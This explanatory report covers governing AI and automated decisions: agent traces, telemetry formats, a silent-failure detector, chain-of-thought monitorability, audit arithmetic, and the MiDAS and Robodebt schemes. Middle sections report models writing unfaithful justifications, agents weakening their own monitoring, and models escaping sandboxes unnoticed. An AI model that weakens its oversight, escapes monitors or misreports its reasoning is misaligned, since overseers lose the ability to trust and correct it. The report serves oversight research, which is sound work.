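Approvals are hard to record when one agent instructs another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that access-control software typically keeps only the most recent caller in such a chain. The log would name the agent that opened a file but omit the officer whose instruction started the chain. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain, giving each agent less authority than the one that instructed it, and making the records tamper-evident. In tests of the core software, investigators could have reconstructed the evidence in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents.

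Even a complete trace wouldn't cover everything the defence might ask about. Mondaq's commentary predicts disputes about how developers trained the model and what human feedback shaped it, and the prosecution may not have that information either. Courts may accept such gaps. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court permitted the use of a proprietary tool in sentencing even though the defendant couldn't examine key parts of its method.

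### Shared formats

If every supplier names the contents of a trace differently, a defence expert has to learn a new format for each case. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, is writing one for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers inputs and outputs, metrics, calls to models and the steps an agent takes.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists recent additions including records of retrieval, details of tool calls and a measure of how much reasoning a model did. The list doesn't include human approval, so an institution would probably have to add its own field for it. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked as in development on 21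 August, with no official release.

Changes like these can matter in a case that lasts for years. One version renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, and software that used the older conventions keeps writing the old name by default. An expert who searches for only one of the names will miss the records that use the other. Each trace should therefore record which version of the format it follows.

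A customer can follow the format and still lack some of the text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed suppliers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers the length of a model's reasoning and a summary of it, but withheld the reasoning itself. Several of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default.

### A detector for plausible failures

Traces help people investigate an error they already suspect, but a fluently worded error may not arouse suspicion. Researchers have therefore tried to detect such errors automatically. There is little evidence of how well this works in practice. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a way to monitor machine learning in production, and only nine of them had evaluated it in live use.

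*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a live trial on a system of agents that Wu designed and runs, which writes regular digests and analyses. In an earlier study of the system, a person reading the output as an ordinary user found about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. In one case, the system turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis" that never happened. Wu calls this a fail-plausible failure.

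The detector first applies five fixed rules that check for signs such as error codes in finished text, repeated filler, or blog posts presented as proven research. If a rule finds something, a language model reads the text and gives a verdict, which it must support with quotations. A program then discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the text. This precaution is justified because an early version of Wu's detector read only the first 2,000 characters of a sound document and reported that the document had been cut short.

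Wu's rules caught all six of the real past failures they were tested on. Wu then disabled the rule responsible for each catch and confirmed that the failure went undetected. This test planted faults in the detector but not in the running agents. It was still worth doing, because the system had once run 67 empty checks for months without detecting the problem.

The rules raised no false alarms on four sound documents, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication, such as an invented conference acceptance. These samples are very small. Even if the four sound documents were a random sample, the result would rule out only false-alarm rates above 53%. The rules caught all six old failures, which is unsurprising because Wu had written them with those failures in mind. Of 24 recorded incidents, 16 left no text that the detector could have read, for example because a process had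 died silently.

Wu ran the detector in shadow mode before letting it affect quality scores and alert a person. Before reading the results, Wu fixed three conditions for the switch:

- No recurring false alarm remained unfixed.
- The detector had made at least one confirmed catch, or had gone through the period without raising an alarm.
- Days without an alarm cost almost nothing in calls to the language model.

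The first run produced a false alarm about repeated star ratings, which Wu fixed the same day. The detector then stayed silent for 26 days, and Wu switched it to live use on 25 July. Over the 12 live days in the study, it raised no alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = 0 / 0

Wu reported it as undefined, as the rules set in advance required, and didn't present the lack of alarms as a success. Another 56 daily records, counted later and running up to 5 October, also contained no alarms.

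The three conditions protect against a noisy detector much better than against a useless one, since a detector that had stopped working would have met all of them. Something similar nearly happened, because the program that launched the detector never loaded the setting that would have made it live. Wu discovered this by testing the switch before using it. On the first live day, the reports wrongly showed the detector's findings as affecting the scores. In all, Wu recorded ten silent failures in the detector itself during the study. A stricter condition would have required the detector to catch known fabrications inserted into the real output during the shadow period.

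The study covers one system, and the person who runs it also built the detector and labelled the incidents, with help from an AI model. Wu accepts that the live trial can't show whether the detector had nothing to catch or was unable to catch anything. The trial supports fixing the conditions in advance more than it supports the detector.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The disclosure tool might write, "The sender is asking about a short delivery. Deliveries have no bearing on what the director knew." This apparent explanation may not accurately describe why the tool rejected the email.

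In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and didn't mention the hint.

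A prosecutor could test a disclosure tool in the same way. She could take 500 emails that the tool has selected and put them in a folder called "Routine". If the tool now rejects 40 of them, and its written reasoning mentions the folder for only 10, someone who relied on the reasoning would miss the real cause for the other 30. She would also need to repeat the test with a neutral folder name, because some answers will change by chance.

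Zaman and Srivastava objected to this measure in July 2026. As Exame reports, they showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The folder name might lead the tool to interpret an email as routine, and the written steps might then describe that interpretation accurately. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but it helps the defence less, because a lawyer can't challenge the influence of a folder name that nobody mentions.

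Written reasoning can also mislead whoever checks it. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. Exame reports that the checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone didn't. A disclosure officer should probably read an email before reading the tool's reasons for rejecting it.

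### Reasoning that never appears

A model can also solve a problem without writing down its reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Sorting an email is usually much easier, so a capable model may be able to do it without writing anything informative about how it decided.

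Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave out content this way in ordinary use. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

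In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

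They also call both abilities imperfect measures of that difficulty. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. It also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a larger model that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so easier monitoring may cost an institution more.

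Another approach, from the field of interpretability, is to inspect the model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Researchers have found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, but they have made progress in translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are even less useful to a prosecutor whose supplier doesn't give customers access to the model's internals.

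### Keeping telemetry out of the agent's control

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If it has permission to change the logging settings, it might turn logging off because logging is slowing down its task. A system should therefore not control its own telemetry.

In the disclosure example, the prosecution could put a separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and its tools. Each request to open a file would go through the gateway, which would record the request and the reply in a store that the agent has no permission to change. For the email about the pallets, the gateway would record "unsupported file type", even though the model wrote that it had seen a standard delivery note. If the gateway fails, the agent should stop too, so that it doesn't carry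 on without a record. A fault in the gateway would therefore delay the whole review.

The checks on the records also need to be independent. Wu found that a program for verifying an audit log still reported "ok" after someone had deleted the entire log. Wu's detector also ran on the same computer as the agents, so both stopped when that computer shut down. An outside machine monitoring a regular signal from that computer would have detected the shutdown.

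A language model used as a monitor may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. AISI warns of this risk when both models come from the same family, as they did in the test where the monitor missed 51% of violations. A monitor from another supplier might help, but the supplier of the model being checked may not allow one. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective.

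A monitor can miss a harmful action even when it has an independent record of what was done. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

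The gateway can preserve a model's written reasoning exactly, but it can't ensure that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its output. When the reasoning conflicts with a recorded tool result, as it does for the delivery note, lawyers should rely on the tool result.

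## Finding wrong decisions once the system is in use

In the disclosure example, the record of the failed attachment helps the company director only if somebody has a reason to look up that email among nearly five million rejected documents. An institution with good records still needs a way to identify the decisions it should review.

### Why the errors stay hidden

Naveed and colleagues list the lack of known correct answers among the main obstacles to monitoring machine learning. The correct answer may arrive late or never, or acting on the output may make it impossible to learn. A bank that grants a mortgage may wait years to learn whether the borrower can repay it, and by then it has used the same model on thousands of other people. If doctors treat a patient after a sepsis alert and she stays well, nobody can tell whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

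Errors are harder to find among refusals than among approvals. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 400. If 30 of the 600 default, the lender knows it was wrong about 5% of the people it approved. It can't calculate the same figure for the people it refused, because they had no loan to repay. If 300 of them would have repaid, the lender wrongly refused ten times as many people as it wrongly approved, but only the 30 defaults appear as errors in its data.

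The lender could estimate how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid by lending to 20 of them, chosen at random. If 15 repay, its best estimate is that 75% of the 400 would have repaid, although with only 20 loans the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The lender would also bear the losses on the five loans that default. A benefit office can check its refusals more easily, because entitlement depends on facts that already exist. An official can reassess a refused claim without waiting to see what happens, but somebody has to choose to do it.

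Institutions often rely on the people affected by a decision to point out mistakes, but most of those people don't. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by claimants. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that 4,955 fraud findings from that period were resolved on appeal. Another 62,784 were not appealed, so about 7% of the total were. When the agency reviewed the unappealed findings, it reversed roughly 44,000 of them.

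Because of errors in notifying these claimants, many learned of the finding only after the deadline for appeals had passed, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit over MiDAS.

### Four detectors

An institution can look for wrong decisions in four main ways, and each has its own blind spots.

| Detector | Cases it covers | What it can miss |
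| --- | --- | --- |
| An official who reviews each case | All of them, before they take effect | Mistakes in rules or data that the official also relies on; anything in a case she passes too quickly |
| Random audit | A small sample from the whole caseload | Rare faults, for weeks or months |
| Appeals and complaints | People who notice a mistake and have the time and confidence to object | Mistakes that people can't see, or that favour them |
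| Statistical drift measures | All of them, but only as totals | Faults present from the start; faults too small to move the totals |

Officials, auditors and tribunals try to work out whether a decision was right. A drift measure shows only that something has changed, so somebody still has to find out whether the change did harm.

### The arithmetic of a random audit

Suppose that a fault spoils 0.5% of the housing-benefit office's 20,000 weekly decisions, or 100 a week. Each Friday an auditor draws 100 of that week's decisions at random and works out the right answers by hand, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes a case. The probability that all 100 are sound is 0.995^100, or 61%, so the probability that she finds at least one wrong decision is

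1 − 0.995^100 = 39%

If she repeats the audit every week, her chances improve, but the fault goes on affecting people.

| Weeks of auditing | Cases checked | Chance of having found the fault | People affected by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 39% | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 63% | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 78% | 300 |
| 5 | 500 | 92% | 500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 1,000 |

To have a 95% chance of finding the fault in the first week, she would need to check about 600 cases, which would take 100 hours. The calculation is the same as for the 3/*n* bound for tests.

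These figures assume the auditor recognises every wrong decision she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding the fault within five weeks falls from 92% to 71%. If she shares the misreading of the law that is built into the rules engine, she will never find it, however many cases she checks. She should therefore start from the regulations and the claimant's original documents, and work out her own answer before she looks at the program's.

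If an auditor finds one wrong decision in a sample of 100, the system could be making anywhere from about 5 to more than 1,000 wrong decisions a week. The auditor would do better to find the cause and then search the decision records for every other case with the same cause.

### Aiming the sample

The auditor can find some faults much faster by choosing which claims to sample. Suppose the fault affects claimants whose rent changes midweek. She doesn't know this, but she knows from experience that mistakes tend to follow a change of circumstances, and 2,000 claims a week involve one. All 100 wrong decisions are among those 2,000, so the error rate there is 5% instead of 0.5%. If she draws her whole sample from that group, she has a 99% chance of finding the fault in the first week.

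But she would then have no chance of finding a fault that affects only people whose circumstances stay the same. A sensible compromise is to draw 50 cases from the 2,000 and 50 from the other 18,000. The first 50 give her a 92% chance of finding the midweek fault in one week, when it has affected 100 people. The purely random audit took five weeks to reach the same chance, by which time the fault had affected 500 people. If an equally common fault occurs among the other 18,000 claims, the second 50 give her a 24% chance of finding it in the first week and a 75% chance within five weeks.

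A targeted sample also needs different arithmetic. Suppose that 3 of the 50 cases with a change of circumstances are wrong and none of the other 50. Three errors in 100 cases might suggest an overall error rate of 3%, or 600 wrong decisions a week. But the first group makes up only a tenth of all claims, so the proper estimate is

0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.6%

or about 120 a week.

How the office selects cases for audit also determines which errors it finds. If it selects them by fraud score, it will mostly examine people it suspects of receiving too much, and may rarely look at claimants who received too little.

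### What a drift measure responds to

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system meets, or in how those cases relate to the right answer. Banks have long measured changes in their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the cases into bands and compares each band's share now, *a*, with its share in some reference period, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

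The index is zero if the shares are identical, and it grows as they move apart. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. Here is the calculation for the office's claimants before and after landlords put up their rents in April:

| Weekly rent | Share before (*e*) | Share after (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
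| Under £100 | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |
| £100 to £149 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| £150 to £199 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| £200 or more | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.221 |

A PSI of 0.22 would normally lead someone to investigate, yet every award may be correct. The rents really did go up.

Suppose that a fault removes the £25 supplement from 100 claimants a week. If 20% of awards normally include a supplement, the share falls to 19.5%. The PSI is then about 0.00016, less than 1/600 of the lower threshold. A more sensitive statistical test would also be unreliable at first, because chance alone typically moves the share by about 0.3 percentage points from one week to the next.

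The index can't detect a change in which decisions are correct either. If Parliament lowers the savings limit and nobody updates the rules engine, the claims look the same and the PSI stays near zero, while the office pays people who no longer qualify. Drift measures are much better at catching a sudden, widespread failure, such as a data feed that starts reporting every income as zero. The office should use them because they cost almost nothing to run, but it still needs the auditor.

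### What organisations measure

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine learning in live use. These sources most often monitored operational performance (such as speed, failures and running costs), changes in the inputs, safety, and changes in the outputs. Only two monitored changes in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Fairness and effects on the business or its users received less attention than drift or speed, and few sources looked for faults concentrated in particular groups of people.

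No source covered all five layers into which the researchers divided a system, from the incoming data to the way people used the results. Only eight covered four layers, and the rest covered fewer. Detection and alerts were largely automatic, but people still did most of the work of investigating what an alert meant.

The review counts publications, and 57 of the 94 came from outside the academic literature, many from companies that sell monitoring tools, so it is better evidence of what people write about and sell than of what a typical benefit office does. Still, the pattern is easy to explain, because a response time is available within a second of the decision, whereas finding the right answer may take several months and some of an official's time.

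The most informative measurements are not the easiest to make. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with Swedish companies and public bodies to describe how organisations should run AI systems. It gives the most weight to evidence gathered after a system has become part of people's real work, because no one can confirm that the system is useful before then.

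### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Experiments suggest that people often miss a model's mistakes, even when they can see how it works, so an official who reviews every case may not catch every mistake before it does harm.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone's model made predictions in the same way, but it used either a few facts about the apartment or many, and only some participants could see its formula. Participants who saw a simple formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected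 that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

Readable models are still useful, because an auditor has time to study a formula, unlike someone pricing one apartment after another. But an office shouldn't expect officials to catch more errors just because it shows them the calculation.

People are better at spotting wrong decisions when they have information the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had displayed some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

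*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI. The caseworkers in Wildeman's study seldom changed a decision to match a score, so there is a risk that experienced officials will reject a score that is right, as well as the risk that they will defer to the software.

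### MiDAS with and without staff

Michigan's records allow a rough, large-scale comparison of decisions made with and without staff. When MiDAS found a conflict between employers' wage reports and a person's claim for unemployment benefit, it automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, and missing the deadline led to a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to this finding, even if the claimant said that she had not meant to give false information. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.

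Many of the conflicts were false because the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine. Her $5,200 in wages averages $400 a week over the quarter, so she appears to have been working throughout her claim.

The agency's final review covered the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

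| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher figure of 93% is often quoted, for example in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). That figure comes from the first batch of about 22,000 cases handled only by computer, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

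The error rate was half as high in the cases investigators handled, but they may not be the reason, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. The agency didn't explain in its announcement how it chose which cases to refer, and those cases may have had stronger evidence to begin with. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant was owed money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

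Even so, 44% is a very high rate of reversal for accusations of fraud that had gone to an investigator. The main reason seems to be that staff applied the same decision trees as the software. According to the court, these required a finding of fraud if the claimant hadn't replied. An interim review of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement found that 72% of the reversals came from wages averaged over a quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) adds that the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Investigators could have tested the accusations by asking for that breakdown at the start, but not by looking only at the average.

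"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. In one claimant's case, the agency's witness said an examiner had made the decisions, but the system's log showed the software moving each case from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later prohibited findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. In June 2023 a federal appeal court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases broke clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). A separate state court case ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people who, according to Carr, had waited nearly nine years.

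### What an override rate shows

Institutions that want to show that their staff use their own judgment often report an override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that staff reject. This rate is easy to collect, but people can readily misinterpret it.

The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that officials reject, does not show whether they reject the right ones. Suppose two officials each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If one rejects exactly those 50 and the other rejects 50 at random, both have an override rate of 5%, but the second on average catches only two or three mistakes and rejects 47 or 48 sound recommendations. A rate of zero is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the software makes no mistakes or that nobody is checking.

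The override rate also depends on how much trouble it is for reviewers to disagree with the software. Consultants advised Michigan's agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions for examiners to review, but to send the case to a manager whenever an examiner disagreed. They also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud. Under those conditions, a low override rate would have reflected pressure from management more than the accuracy of the software.

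The office can test whether an official catches mistakes by mixing, say, 40 cases with known wrong recommendations into her normal work and intercepting her decisions on them before anyone receives a letter. If she rejects 10 of the 40 recommendations, she is probably catching about a quarter of the mistakes of that kind.

Override rates are more useful for comparisons over time. If the rate falls from 5% to 1% just after managers set a target for clearing cases faster, and the software hasn't changed, officials are probably checking less. The reasons officials give for overrides are even more useful. If officials cite a missing disability supplement in 30 of a month's 50 overrides, the office has found a fault that its drift measures would have missed.

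### Robodebt and the signals that changed nothing

These methods help only if the institution acts on what it finds. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years after people inside and outside the government had identified its central mistake.

Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security, began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It used the same arithmetic as MiDAS over a longer period, dividing a person's annual income from tax records into 26 equal fortnights. If the average was higher than the income she had reported for a fortnight, she had to prove that she had not been overpaid. Before the scheme, compliance officers had examined the files with the largest discrepancies by hand, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge's speech (Kyrou, 2024),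 explains that Robodebt removed this step and added an unjustified 10% recovery fee. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

An outside investigator can reach the wrong conclusion if the institution controls what the investigator sees. Government lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. By the end of 2016 there was public criticism of the scheme's accuracy and doubt about its legality. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with how it worked. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, then examined it and concluded in April that it met the legal requirements, so it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman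 during that investigation.

Appeals did detect the mistake. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal that heard first appeals made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's conclusion, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered.

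The department then complied with rulings like this in the individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished, because the tribunal usually published decisions only on appeal. The department also didn't mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against challenging one decision included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The secretary who ran the department never learned of the adverse rulings.

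Officials gave the volume of tribunal decisions as part of their explanation. The New Daily reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission on Robodebt that she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year. Even if nobody had time to read them all, the branch could have recorded why it lost each case and counted how often each reason came up, and a few dozen rulings a year against the same method would have stood out.

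About 545 tribunal decisions considered averaging, roughly one for every 700 people from whom the scheme wrongly took money. An office that judged the scheme by the number of appeals it lost would have thought it was working well. The share of appeals it lost was far more informative, because about four in five of those decisions went against averaging.

The other detectors would have been unlikely to find the mistake. It was there from the start, so measuring drift would not have revealed it. An auditor who checked whether the software had divided the annual income correctly would have passed every case. Only someone who compared the average with a person's actual payslips, or with the law, could have found the mistake.

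Robodebt continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* notes that the Federal Court later said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question. The Australian Government has accepted that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before a court did. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

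Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aim to get signs of a problem to someone who can act on them. They include systems for identifying significant tribunal rulings and bringing them to the department's secretary, publication of first-level decisions with wide implications, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

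Kyrou describes how legislation for a new tribunal would put some of this into effect. The tribunal's president would have to report systemic problems to ministers and publish significant decisions. The president could also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members would have to consider. Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017, though he concedes the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle.

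## Operational readiness before the system is relied upon

Before an institution starts using a system, it can check whether warnings like the ones about Robodebt would reach someone able to act on them. Such checks are part of operational readiness, which means the institution has shown that it has the people, procedures, telemetry and fallbacks to run the system and correct its errors. A fallback is a tested way to keep deciding cases when the system is off.

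Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, points out that an AI agent that performs well in tests may still lack an owner, monitoring or a way to undo a release. Certification is an outside body's statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The statement is the same for every buyer, so it can't show that a particular office has anyone to answer calls for help. Legal permission shows even less. The Utah Department of Commerce, for example, says that letting a company try out medical AI under relaxed rules is not an endorsement of the company's technology.

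A housing-benefit office's rules engine could pass every test and be certified, but the office would still be unprepared for a failure if the only person able to switch it off were on holiday. Readiness is specific to one institution running one version of the software at one scale, and it can lapse when staff leave.

### Readiness reviews before software

Since the 1990s, the US Department of Energy has required operational readiness reviews before its more hazardous nuclear facilities start up, or restart after a long shutdown. Reviewers examine the equipment, the staff and the management together. They read the procedures, question operators and watch them carry out drills. The contractor that runs the facility does its own review first, and the department then sends a separate team. NASA holds similar reviews to check that hardware, software, staff and procedures match the system it is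 about to operate.

Google applied the idea to commercial software. According to its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), the engineers who keep Google's large services running take over a service only after a production readiness review, which covers matters such as monitoring, emergency response and capacity. Until then the developers have to run the service themselves, which gives them a good reason to fix what the review finds.

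Breck, Cai and colleagues, also at Google, adapted this to machine learning in *The ML Test Score* (2017). They listed 28 tests in four groups: data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The overall score is the lowest of the four group scores. A team with half a point for monitoring and 7 points in each of the other three groups scores 0.5.

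That rubric covers whether a team can quickly return to an earlier model, but not whether anyone will hear an appeal. Leaving out appeals is reasonable for a search engine. But when a benefit office's software goes wrong, it harms people outside the organisation, so the office's review also has to cover appeals and the reversal of past decisions.

### What the housing-benefit office would have to show

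If the office replaces its rules engine, the new system needs a named owner who can stop it without asking permission. A name in a document is weak evidence that the owner can do this. The reviewer could test it by phoning the owner without warning on a Friday evening, saying that awards are wrong, and timing how long it takes to stop payments in a realistic copy of the system. The UK government's reference model for public bodies treats a change of owner without a handover within ten working days as a reason to pause the service. The owner's bonus or promotion shouldn't depend mainly on launching by a certain date.

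Injecting faults can show that the telemetry records them, but a readiness review must also test whether staff notice them. For example, the reviewer could secretly disconnect the disability register from the copy while staff run it as though it were live. The office makes about 500 decisions an hour, and a fifth of awards include the £25 supplement. If someone understood the alert and stopped the engine within ten minutes, about 17 claimants would have lost their supplement had the copy been live. If staff would have learned of the fault only from complaints three working days later, 2,400 claimants would have lost it.

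Alarm thresholds should be calculated. Suppose about four register queries normally go unanswered each day. An alarm set at six would go off about once a week through ordinary variation, and staff would soon ignore it. An alarm set at ten would go off by chance only about twice a year, and if a fault tripled the normal rate, it would still go off on about three days in four.

Each alarm also needs an action attached to it. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) distinguishes monitoring from assurance, which determines whether a system may stay in use. Under the UK model, services similarly set accuracy thresholds before launch and pause if their accuracy falls below the lowest one. The default minimum for software that helps to decide eligibility is 92% accuracy, or 95% where the risk is critical. At 95%, the housing-benefit office could still make 1,000 wrong awards a week.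 Departments may set higher standards, and they should do so for a rules engine.

The fallback is harder to prove because it needs people. Calculating all 20,000 awards by hand at ten minutes each would take about 95 officials working a 35-hour week. But only 2,000 claims a week involve a change of circumstances. About ten officials could calculate those by hand, and the office could repeat last week's award for everyone else. If last week's awards were already wrong, it would have to repeat an earlier week's. The reviewer should ask to see the officials who would do this work do it for a day with the engine off.

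Rollback, which means returning to the previous version of the software, is quicker than a manual fallback but works in fewer situations. The old version may be unable to read data that the new one has rearranged, or it may apply outdated law. Rollback also does not change decisions already made.

The office will need staff for appeals from the first day. Suppose claimants dispute 1% of decisions, or 200 a week, and each dispute takes an official two hours. Twelve officials can barely keep up. If confusion over the new letters triples the number of disputes, the same twelve will fall behind by 390 a week. After ten weeks the backlog will be 3,900 disputes, which would take them more than four months to clear even if no new ones arrived. The evidence to ask for is a rota with names on it and an agreed source of extra staff.

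Finally, the office must be able to find and reverse decisions it has already made. The reviewer could plant a fault in a copy of the decision records and ask staff to list everyone affected. A search for awards with no supplement would return about 16,000 claims a week, nearly all of them correct, while a search for the recorded reason "no answer from register" would return the 20 affected claims. Staff should then correct a few of these awards, issue the payments, send the letters, and correct the figures in the debt team's files.

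Some harm can't be reversed this way. A back payment of £500 doesn't return a flat to someone who has lost it. The office could therefore wait several days before stopping any award, so that an official can check the decision, and apply increases immediately.

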